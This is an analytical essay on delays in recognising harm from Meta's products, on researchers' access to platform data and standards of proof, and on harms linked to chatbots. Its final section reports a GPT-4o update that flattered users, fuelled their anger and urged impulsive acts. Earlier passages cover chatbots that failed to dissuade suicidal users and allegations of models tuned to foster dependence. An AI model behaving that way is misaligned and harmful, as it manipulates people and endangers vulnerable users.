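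Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms* objects more broadly that the slides contain no evidence of cause and effect. That is right, because the researchers asked girls what had made them feel worse, and people can overestimate or underestimate such effects. The slides still gave Facebook a good reason to run an experiment.

Haugen's documents also described a test of Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on a post from everyone except its author. The test is among the 19 internal studies of teenagers' health covered in *Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative (DIGI)*, from Harvard's Shorenstein Center. The company introduced Daisy in November 2019 to reduce teenagers' anxiety about likes. Measures related to revenue fell in its tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the tests showed no improvement in overall well-being. Like counts were not hidden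 by default for under-18s until the 2026 settlement, and the Daisy results are some evidence that this change will do less than its supporters hope.

### Project Mercury

Almost everything known about Project Mercury comes from lawyers for American school districts that were suing Meta and three other companies. In November 2025 they filed a brief that quoted Meta's internal documents. The documents were not public at the time, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication.

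The plaintiffs' brief dates the start of the project to 2019. In 2020, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. They quote one employee who wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison" and another who worried that silence would look like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. They also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

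Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the method was flawed. LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) quotes him as saying the study found only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. Stone said Mercury was a pilot to test whether researchers could remove the effect of such expectations. It failed to do so, and Meta did not continue it.

The objection is fair, and it applies equally to the six-week experiment that Allcott and colleagues published in 2025. But the pattern Stone described has two possible explanations. People who believe Facebook is bad for them may feel better because they expected to, or they may believe it because Facebook does make them feel worse.

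The public lost less from Meta's silence about Mercury than the comparison with tobacco implies, because economists had already published a similar result in March 2020 from their 2018 deactivation experiment. The greater loss was probably the larger study that would have followed the pilot, since Meta could have recruited far more people than any university. The reported passages give no separate result for teenage girls, so they do not prove that the alleged statement to Congress was false.

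### Scam ads

According to a Reuters story published on 6 November 2025, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta also estimated that its users saw 15 billion scam ads a day with clear signs of fraud. That averages between four and five ads for each of its more than three billion daily users. The story won a Pulitzer Prize and appears in full in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

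According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Suspected advertisers below that threshold had to pay more to win ad auctions, which reduced the number of scam ads but raised the income from each one that ran. Managers expected fines of up to $1 billion. Ads with higher legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, or $7 billion a year, seven times the largest fine they expected.

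Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the company had later arrived at a lower figure, which he declined to give. He also said that users' reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that overall ad revenue had fallen slightly in tests of the higher auction prices. Even if half of the estimated revenue came from legitimate ads, $8 billion would remain.

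A scam is a distinct event that its victims usually discover, but nobody outside Meta could see the total. In 2023, by Meta's own count, Facebook and Instagram users sent it about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Yet a British regulator found in 2024, before the leak, that Meta's products had played a part in 54% of the previous year's losses from payment scams. A regulator could measure fraud losses without access to Meta's data because they appear in payment records, but no similar records exist for teenagers' moods.

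### How much of the delay secrecy explains

| Finding | Year Meta had it | Year the public learned of it | Disclosure gap | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram and body image | 2019 | 2021 | 2 years | employee's leak |
| Feeling better after a week off Facebook | 2020 | 2025 | 5 years | plaintiffs' court filing |
| Share of revenue from scams and banned goods | 2024 | 2025 | 1 year | documents seen by Reuters |

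These gaps are much shorter than most recognition delays. If Meta had published Mercury in 2020, the 15-year delay before the US Surgeon General's advisory could have been at most three years shorter. The first small public studies of Facebook and mood appeared in 2013, six years before the Instagram slide, so for most of the delay there is no sign that the company knew more than outside researchers.

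Secrecy mattered more for the skewed delivery of job and housing ads, because Facebook kept the records to itself. The table also leaves out findings that are still private, because the gap before the public learns of them has not ended.

### Leaks, lawsuits and scraping

A leak requires an employee who is willing to risk a career. Lawsuits are a more regular source of internal documents, because in American courts each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Discovery is slow, and although many of the cases against Meta were under way by 2023, the Mercury brief appeared two years later. Meta also asked the judge to strike the documents from the record, though Stone said it objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal.

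In August 2026, a former Meta data scientist testified to a jury in Oakland that the company had rejected a proposal to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default because of its effect on core business measures, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*. Meta settled with most of the states within days. In October, newly unredacted filings showed that Meta had set a goal of getting academics to "turn against" Jonathan Haidt, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. The filings also describe Meta rebuffing employees who wanted to study teenagers' health.

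After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*, by Haidt and his colleague Zachary Rausch, introduces a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies that came from whistleblowers and litigation. Leakers and plaintiffs choose documents that support their case, so a collection like this will overstate how often the company's research found harm. It is unknown how many studies with reassuring results Meta has kept internal, and the company could correct the imbalance by releasing them.

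Outsiders can also collect data themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues used scraping, in which software copies pages automatically, to collect YouTube's recommendations. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension to learn how political advertisers on Facebook chose their audiences.

### How outside access closed

Facebook suspended the accounts of the New York University researchers in August 2021, saying that their extension broke its rules and that it had to comply with the Federal Trade Commission's privacy order, which followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal. An official at the commission wrote to the company that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. Still, Facebook had some reason to be wary of academics, because a university researcher had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica.

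In 2023 Twitter, now X, ended free use of its programming interface (API), which researchers had used to collect tweets in bulk. The version suited to research costs at least $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and academics track how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) concludes from this that companies can withdraw voluntary access whenever they like. Belli co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team in 2017, when companies were starting to give outsiders access.

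The timing was poor for anyone who wanted to check on the new protections for teenagers. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to independently verify whether Meta's new time limits work. The settlement provides for an auditor, but someone reporting on one company's promises does not replace a field of researchers.

### What Article 40 has opened

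The European Union has made access a legal duty. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use each month. It covers two kinds of data, and progress on them has been very different:

| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | posts anyone can see | internal records, such as reported posts |
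| In force since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who decides | the platform | a national regulator, usually Ireland's |
| Who may apply | independent researchers, with or without a university | researchers at a research institution |
| Result by autumn 2026 | patchy access, one fine | no approvals by mid-September |

X had no process for assessing applications for public data in the first five months and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7%. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports these figures, drawing on the European Commission's December 2025 decision to fine X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. The Commission also decided that a platform may not use its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data. This may be the most useful part of the decision, because researchers who scrape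 do not have to wait for a platform's reply.

X has promised free access and faster decisions. The Commission accepted its plan in July 2026 and gave it six months, although the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). According to tracking described on Snurblog, the media scholar Axel Bruns's blog, X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters.

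Even approved researchers may not get good data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) points out that each platform decides which formats, accounts and past records to include, and that the data researchers receive differs from what users see.

Non-public data matters more for measuring harm, but the law has so far given researchers almost none of it. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the request in February 2026 on five of seven points. The team had not proved that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority, and had not justified the data and time periods closely enough.

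Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves in part, and they defend strict conditions for data this sensitive. They advise treating an application as a legal proceeding and involving the university's lawyers and security staff from the start, which small teams will find hard. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). None had succeeded by mid-September, as Bruns (2026) reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, his notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

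The most valuable records would be the results of the companies' own tests of new features on randomly chosen users. Bruns writes that researchers have asked for these results. Outsiders could use them to estimate a feature's effect without running an experiment. But applicants for the data have to describe it without ever having seen it, and the catalogues that platforms must publish to help them are still superficial.

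Article 40 will soon apply beyond social media. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, and OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

### Does research make a company worse off?

A company that studies the harm it does creates evidence against itself. The cost can be roughly estimated as

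expected legal cost of a study = chance it finds harm × increase in the chance of losing in court × size of the loss

Suppose a company is considering a $5 million study that has a 50% chance of finding harm, and that finding harm would raise its chance of losing a $10 billion lawsuit by 10 percentage points. The study would add an expected legal cost of 0.5 × 0.1 × $10 billion = $500 million, a hundred times the cost of running it, so a cautious lawyer would advise against it.

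Similar reasoning appears at Meta. A senior data analyst told a Tennessee jury in August 2026 that the company should not release its user research because the 2021 leak had shown how others would misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The analyst's concern was publicity, though, and none of the reported documents shows Meta cancelling a study because of its legal cost.

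The argument also omits that a company that finds a harm early can fix it and face fewer victims later. Ignorance doesn't fully protect a company either, since American courts can hold it liable for dangers it should have known about. Whether a company benefits from looking for a harm depends on how likely outsiders are to find it themselves. When outsiders have no data, the company risks little by not looking, so closing off access and avoiding internal research reinforce each other. Medicine regulators weaken the incentive to avoid research by making some research and reporting compulsory.

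### Companies that published

Some companies have published unwelcome findings. In December 2017 Facebook acknowledged on its own website that people who spend a lot of time passively reading posts tend to feel worse afterwards. In 2014, one of its data scientists and two academics had published an experiment on 689,003 users, in which people who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words, though the effect was tiny. People objected that Facebook had manipulated users' feeds without asking them, and the company would have avoided the outcry by keeping the test private.

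Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 election is the strongest counter-example, since its results on giving up Facebook agreed in direction with Mercury's. According to Reason (2025), 8 of the study's 27 authors worked for Meta. Reason also noted that a widely shared X post called the results "shocking" when the study had found little evidence of harm, so the analyst's fear that findings would be misread has some basis. But the results took more than four years to appear. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project as an outsider, judged the research sound but titled his assessment *Independence by permission* because Meta had decided what the academics could study.

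Permission can also end when a company is sold. In 2021 Twitter itself published the study of its holdout group, the users it had kept on the old feed. The study, which Belli co-wrote, found that ranking favoured right-leaning politicians in six of seven countries. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed nearly all of the machine-learning ethics team within days.

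## False alarms and the standard of proof

Even if outsiders could read every company's records, authorities would still have to decide how much evidence is enough to call a product harmful. They set that standard differently, and a strict one can delay recognition by years.

In 2023 and 2024, three American bodies published advice on social media and adolescents' mental health. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared their advice. The three bodies cited 617 scientific articles of broadly similar kinds, but had less than 1% of their sources in common. In May 2023, the US Surgeon General called for further limits on children's access. A committee of the National Academies, which advise Congress, found that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents'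 health across the whole population, and cautioned against strict age limits. The American Psychological Association considered social media neither inherently good nor bad for young people.

The Surgeon General asked whether research had shown social media to be safe, and the committee asked whether research had shown it to be harmful. Their positions are compatible because weak evidence shows neither, so the advice depends on whether safety or harm has to be proven.

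### A cycle that keeps evidence scarce

Amy Orben, whose 2019 analysis with Przybylski found tiny average effects, once thought that the answer was patience. In an interview with Neri, in *The Need for Nuance in the Tech Use Debate*, she argued that careful science takes time and that people should let it run its course. By 2025 she had concluded that science was too slow. Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, wrote that companies develop and release new technologies faster than scientists can assess them. J. Nathan Matias runs a research lab on technology at Cornell University. According to the University of Cambridge, where Orben works, their argument runs as follows:

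1. Technology companies release products to millions of people but spend too little on safety research, which leaves the work to scientists at universities and charities.
2. Those scientists have a fraction of the companies' money and cannot get the data they need.
3. They therefore cannot produce good evidence of cause and effect in time.
4. Without that evidence, governments struggle to regulate, and companies cite the lack of evidence as a reason to leave them alone.
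5. Companies that expect little regulation have even less reason to pay for safety research.

The claim about money and data is the best supported. In a 2025 *Nature* column, *The fight to keep big tech in check*, Orben wrote that funders pay for research only once concern about a technology has reached a critical level, and that collecting good data then takes years. TikTok reached 17.7 million monthly users in Britain, or 26% of the population, just two years after its 2018 launch there. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), universities, government bodies and civil-society groups cited more research and law in US federal consultations on AI than other commenters. This fits the idea that outsiders carry the burden of proof, though the number of citations does not measure their quality.

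The other steps need qualifying. Meta did study teenagers, so its failing was secrecy at least as much as a lack of research, though secrecy had much the same effect on outsiders. A lack of data also doesn't explain every late study, as the college study of Facebook showed.

The link between missing evidence and weak regulation is the least reliable one in the cycle. The European Union passed rules on recommender systems before anyone had measured their effect on political opinion, and YouTube changed its recommendations before the first large audit. The cycle still explains why governments and companies often don't act this early.

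### Minimum viable evidence

Usually researchers have to establish that a product causes harm before anyone tests a remedy. Orben and Matias want both to happen at once. Under their "minimum viable evidence" system, policymakers and researchers would agree on a lower threshold of evidence for starting to test remedies. Panels of affected people, members of the public or a "science court" of experts could set it. The threshold would drop further if a company obstructed independent research and was not open about its own safety tests.

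Suppose early evidence suggests that videos that play automatically reduce teenagers' sleep. A regulator could have a company switch off autoplay for a random tenth of its teenage users and compare their sleep with that of the other teenagers. The test would show whether the remedy works and whether autoplay was causing the problem.

The lower threshold gives companies with safe products a reason to share their data, because sharing keeps the threshold high. A company with a harmful product may still hide its data, but doing so no longer prevents action.

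Obstruction is not in itself evidence of harm. Facebook cited privacy when it refused to give the US housing department data on who saw its ads, and some refusals of that kind will be sincere. If the feature is harmless, its users lose something they liked because of the company's secrecy. That loss is tolerable when the result is a limited test, but much harder to justify when the result is a ban.

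Orben and Matias also propose public registries where people report harm from technology. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes a related idea, in which unconfirmed harms would move up, down or off a list as evidence came in. Registries suit discrete harms, but a student whose mood Facebook had lowered slightly would have no specific incident to report.

### Tobacco, fossil fuels and calls for more evidence

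Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that industries have often called for more evidence to delay regulation. They give three quotations and ask readers to guess the source of each. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, an opponent of climate regulation, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third is from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing a California AI safety bill.

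S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run the company's campaign of delay. He later broke with the company and wrote that a demand for scientific proof is always a recipe for inaction. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, add that tobacco companies drowned out independent research on lung cancer when policy was being decided. Weak federal rules then overrode stronger state efforts.

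The quotations are strikingly similar, but like the lists of past hazards, they are a biased sample, because nobody collects such statements about products that turned out to be harmless. We therefore can't infer from the similarity whether AI is dangerous. The tobacco case does show that a company can call for evidence while its own staff know the answer, which is a good reason not to let the company choose the standard of proof.

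The kind of evidence demanded matters as well as the amount. Felton argues that a trial in which one person quits social media cannot measure harm to a whole community. Insisting on such trials therefore makes that harm impossible to establish. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about AI, where researchers can easily test a model for openly hostile statements about a group but struggle to measure subtler bias.

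The most useful contribution of Casper and colleagues is a distinction between two types of rule. Substantive regulation limits what a company may do with its product, as a ban on a food ingredient does. Process regulation governs how the company works, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. They accept that poor evidence can justify postponing substantive rules. Poor evidence is instead a reason to adopt process rules, because reporting incidents or monitoring a product after release produces the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures for AI. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine as of February 2025, and the United States and Britain one each.

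Process rules would also weaken the legal incentive to avoid research, because a careful company is no longer at a disadvantage when every company must document its risks. Critics object that the paperwork is a burden and that information gathered under mild rules will lead to strict ones. Casper and colleagues answer that if the information persuades lawmakers to go further, evidence-based policy has worked as intended.

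Casper and colleagues mainly criticized a 2024 article by 17 researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, who wanted a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper's group complained that the article's proposals were vague and that five of the 17 had not disclosed ties to industry. But the two groups' positions are fairly close. Casper's group would also want strong evidence before a ban. Bommasani and colleagues, writing for California in 2025, counted predictions and simulations as evidence, noting that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do damage. They also recommended a system for reporting AI harms.

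### Panics over radio, comics and television

The first argument for a high standard of proof is that people have often been alarmed about technology before. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes how Mary Preston, an American paediatrician, studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 in 1941. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and that many listened the way an alcoholic drinks. Americans owned 44 million radios in 1940, up from 1.5 million in 1923.

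In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. Legislators restricted comics, but adolescent aggression remained a problem. A US task force later named television as a major contributor to violence, although earlier studies had found that it did not make children more aggressive. Researchers then asked the same questions about video games and social media.

Orben describes a cycle of four stages. The public becomes worried about a new technology. Politicians win attention by sharing the worry, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the previous technology. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and the public worries about that instead.

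Past false alarms are a serious argument against acting on first impressions. In each decade the warnings came from respectable people with some research behind them, and a government that acted on all of them would have restricted radio, comics, television and games. The restrictions would also have done harm that was harder to see. Blaming comics for delinquency is easier than dealing with poverty or bad schools, so a panic can draw attention away from larger causes.

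But the history does not show that the older technologies were harmless. By Orben's account, concern faded because something newer came along, before anyone had settled the question. Radio appears to have done American children little harm, yet broadcasts in Rwanda in 1994 drew people into genocide. The effect depended on what the stations broadcast, so researchers could never have answered whether radio in general was harmful.

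In 2020, Orben accepted Collingridge's point that a technology may be too entrenched to change by the time the evidence is complete. But she rejected the precautionary principle, under which a company must prove its product safe before selling it, because it neglects the benefits of new technology. She preferred that governments decide early, monitor the results and correct mistakes. Minimum viable evidence develops the same idea.

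Several alarms about digital products have also weakened. The claim that Cambridge Analytica swung an election has little support, the claim that YouTube radicalized its viewers remains unproven, and researchers still dispute how much social media harms the average teenager. American Action Forum's *Lessons from Past Technopanics for Current Social Media Debates*, written after the 2021 Facebook leak, argues that users and companies usually adapt without new laws. One of its examples, Instagram's option to hide like counts, now looks weaker because Meta did not hide them by default for teenagers until the 2026 settlement.

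Its example of a law with harmful side effects is better. In 2018 Congress made websites liable for knowingly assisting sex trafficking. Some sites responded by removing far more than the law targeted, and Tumblr banned all sexually explicit content.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has extended the argument to chatbots. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in American states and warns against moral panic. Many of the bills copy rules for social media, such as age checks for all users or bans for minors. Age checks can require every adult to give a company personal information so that it can identify the children, and bans take away the help children get from chatbots along with the risks.

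Ambrose accepts that recent child suicides and shootings show a clear need for some regulation. The think tank supports parental controls, rules for conversations about suicide, and a setting that lets parents mark a device as a child's. It wants safeguards aimed at documented harms. This approach works well for deaths, which are recorded, but badly for diffuse harms, which may go undocumented for a decade or more.

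### How often alarms prove false

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner tried to count false alarms. They collected 88 cases, mostly in health and the environment, that critics of regulation had called overreactions, and checked each against later science.

| What Hansen and Tickner concluded | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
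| Nobody regulated the supposed risk | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| The remedy created a different risk | 6 |
| Authorities regulated a risk that did not exist | 4 |

The four genuine mistakes were an American vaccination campaign against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiated food, and extra maize planting in case a crop disease returned. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, but the mechanism appears not to operate in humans. Nobody could have known this at the time.

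Four false alarms in 88 cases is an undercount, because an alarm counts only if a government acted on it. The scare over a supposed link between the measles vaccine and autism therefore doesn't count, although it led British parents to refuse the vaccine. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, there would be 15 false alarms and 28 real risks, so about one in three of these 43 cases would be a false alarm.

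The list is still embarrassing for the critics, who presumably chose their best examples and were wrong about at least 28 of them. But it cannot show how often new warnings are right. Regulators had usually required a lot of evidence before acting, and they would act on more false alarms if they required less.

### When to act and when to wait

Both kinds of mistake have a price, so the right standard of proof depends on what is at stake. A simple rule is to act when

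probability of harm × avoidable cost > cost of the safeguard

Acting is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds the break-even probability. To calculate the break-even probability, divide the cost of the safeguard, including whatever users lose, by the harm the safeguard would prevent.

Suppose a feature would do $100 million of damage a year if it is harmful, and a safeguard that prevents all of it costs $20 million a year. The safeguard breaks even if the probability of harm is 20%. If the probability is only 10%, the safeguard prevents an expected $10 million of damage a year, half of what it costs, and is not worth having yet.

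Now suppose a two-year study will settle the question, and count the costs over ten years. Acting now means paying for the safeguard for two years, which costs $40 million, and keeping it for another eight only if the study finds harm. That adds 10% of $160 million, for a total of $56 million. The cost of waiting depends on whether the harm is reversible:

- If the harm stops as soon as the safeguard arrives, waiting costs 10% of two years' damage, or $20 million, plus the same $16 million for later years. The total is $36 million.
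- If two years of use make the damage permanent, the safeguard comes too late to help. Waiting then costs 10% of ten years' damage, or $100 million.

| Expected cost at a 10% chance of harm | Act now | Wait two years | Better choice | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible harm | $56 million | $36 million | wait | 20% |
| Irreversible harm | $56 million | $100 million | act | about 5% |

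The evidence is the same in both rows, but the sensible decision differs. Harm can be irreversible because people die or never recover, or because a product becomes too entrenched to change.

Safeguards can have irreversible effects too. If this safeguard also permanently destroyed $50 million of business after a false alarm, the break-even probability for the reversible harm would rise from 20% to 36%. This is the strongest reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a reporting rule.

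The result also depends on how soon the study arrives. If the chance of harm is 30%, waiting loses an average of $10 million a year, or $20 million over two years and $110 million over 11 years, the median evidence delay for the digital harms. A longer wait also gives a reversible harm more time to become permanent. This supports lowering the threshold for a company that withholds data, even if its secrecy isn't evidence of whether the product is harmful.

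No single standard of proof fits all of these cases. *The Case Against Social Media*, from After Babel, presents its evidence as a lawyer would at a trial. The civil standard of "more likely than not" is reasonable for making a company pay damages, but a regulator who applied it to cheap safeguards would reject many worthwhile ones.

The swine flu campaign illustrates the rule. In January 1976, twelve soldiers in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The 1957 and 1968 pandemics had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination prevented the entire cost, the break-even probability of a pandemic was 2% to 3.5%. If it prevented half, the break-even probability was 4% to 7%. The experts Ford consulted voted unanimously to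 go ahead.

The pandemic never came. Officials stopped the campaign after vaccinating 40 million people, because the vaccine appeared to raise the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. Vaccination and lawsuits together cost about $224 million. Even including that cost, the break-even probability was at most about 6% for a fully effective vaccine, before counting the deaths. The decision was therefore defensible given what people knew in March, but two small studies soon suggested that the virus was mild, which gave Ford's advisers reason to repeat the calculation.

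One member of the vaccine committee suggested making and storing the vaccine until the danger was clearer. The head of the Center for Disease Control rejected this because people would fall ill while health workers were distributing the doses. Software rarely has that problem. A company can build a safeguard, test it on a random share of users, and switch it on for everyone within a day if the test finds harm. Users outside the test remain exposed while it runs, so this approach does not suit a harm that kills quickly. For reversible harms, it has little downside and shortens the wait for protection. It also fits the advice in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) to act on the best evidence available, state the uncertainties, and revise the controls as evidence accumulates.

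## AI chatbots measured on the same scale

Delays in recognizing ChatGPT's harms are measured from 2023, when it reached 100 million monthly users by an estimate Reuters reported, so none can yet be longer than three years. ChatGPT is a general chatbot, which answers questions on any subject, while companion chatbots play a lasting character, such as a friend or a romantic partner. Many people confide in ChatGPT too, so the two kinds overlap, but regulators and courts dealt with companion chatbots first.

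### Companion chatbots and the first deaths

Replika is an app that generates a "virtual friend", which can be set up as a friend, partner or mentor. On 2 February 2023, a day after analysts published their estimate of ChatGPT's growth, Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika's American maker, Luka, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) cites tests by journalists, who found that the app gave children wholly unsuitable replies. Users signed up with only a name, an email address and a gender, and the app did not block those who admitted to being under age. The authority added that an app designed to act on people's moods could increase the risk to fragile users.

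The Garante, Italy's privacy authority, relied on press tests, app-store reviews and its own check of the sign-up process, without any study of users' health. It acted under privacy law, which does not require proof of injury. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, according to its press release *AI*.

The first widely reported death came weeks after the order. In late March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* interviewed the widow of a man in his thirties who had died by suicide after talking intensely for six weeks with a chatbot called Eliza. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reports that the man had become very anxious about the climate, and that the chatbot did not try to dissuade him when he mentioned suicide. His widow and his psychiatrist believed he would have lived without the chatbot, though his widow had worried about his mental state before the conversations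 began. Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation called the death "a grave precedent". OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023) lists the death as an AI incident, but describes the chatbot as based on ChatGPT in one place and on GPT-J, a different model, in another.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, learned only afterwards that he had formed a relationship with a character on the companion service Character.AI, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. She sued in October 2024. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* calls it the first wrongful-death suit against a chatbot company. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's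 *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The agreement came 15 months after the filing, and no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the death.

Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors in November 2025, according to Humanoid Liability, a website about claims against AI companies. New York's law on AI companions took effect the same month, and California's followed in January 2026. Both laws require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

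On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists high costs first and "potential litigation related liabilities" second, so it is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company announced that in December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

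The bankruptcy is weak evidence of how harmful the service was, because expensive products can fail without harming anyone. It could also make any harm harder to study, because the company said it would not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18 to the buyer. That protects their privacy, but the best records of how companion chatbots affected teenagers may be lost to researchers, as YouTube's recommendations from before 2019 are.

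### ChatGPT and the lawsuits against OpenAI

Regulators turned to general chatbots later. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. Regulators use such inquiries to find out whether a harm exists, so this one falls short of official recognition. That month OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT. It had also announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send conversations showing acute distress to a model that reasons for longer before replying.

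A California court had coordinated several mental-health cases against OpenAI by February 2026, according to the company's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). There were 33 by December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June, and eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it wasn't. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and feeding delusions. The states also allege that OpenAI made its models agreeable and human-like to make users dependent on them.

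Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that it has age-specific protections many other AI products lack. In February, the company had asked the public to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. That is a fair point about any complaint, and a reason not to treat the number of suits as a measure of harm.

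OpenAI made its most visible change to ChatGPT on 18 August 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens. The system automatically gives users this version if they state an age from 13 to 17 or if it estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. The teen version restricts content on suicide and self-harm and bans romantic chats (Ortutay, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*).

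AP's *A Reckoning on Social Media Addiction Came Late for Many Kids* (2026) sets the roughly four years from ChatGPT's launch to its teen accounts against the twelve from Meta's purchase of Instagram in 2012 to Instagram's teen accounts in 2024. The two counts start from different events:

| Starting point | Instagram's teen accounts | ChatGPT's teen accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 14 years | 4 years |
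| Purchase by Meta | 12 years | does not apply |
| 100 million monthly users | 11 years | 3 years |

OpenAI was eight to ten years faster from either starting point, but the two launches were only two years apart. By then, parents, courts and legislatures were pressing every company about children's safety. A product released in 2022 will look quick to respond to pressure that peaked in 2026, even if its makers learned nothing from Instagram.

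### An update withdrawn within days

The fastest correction on record for any of these products was OpenAI's reversal of an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flatter its users. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model tried to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff saw that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

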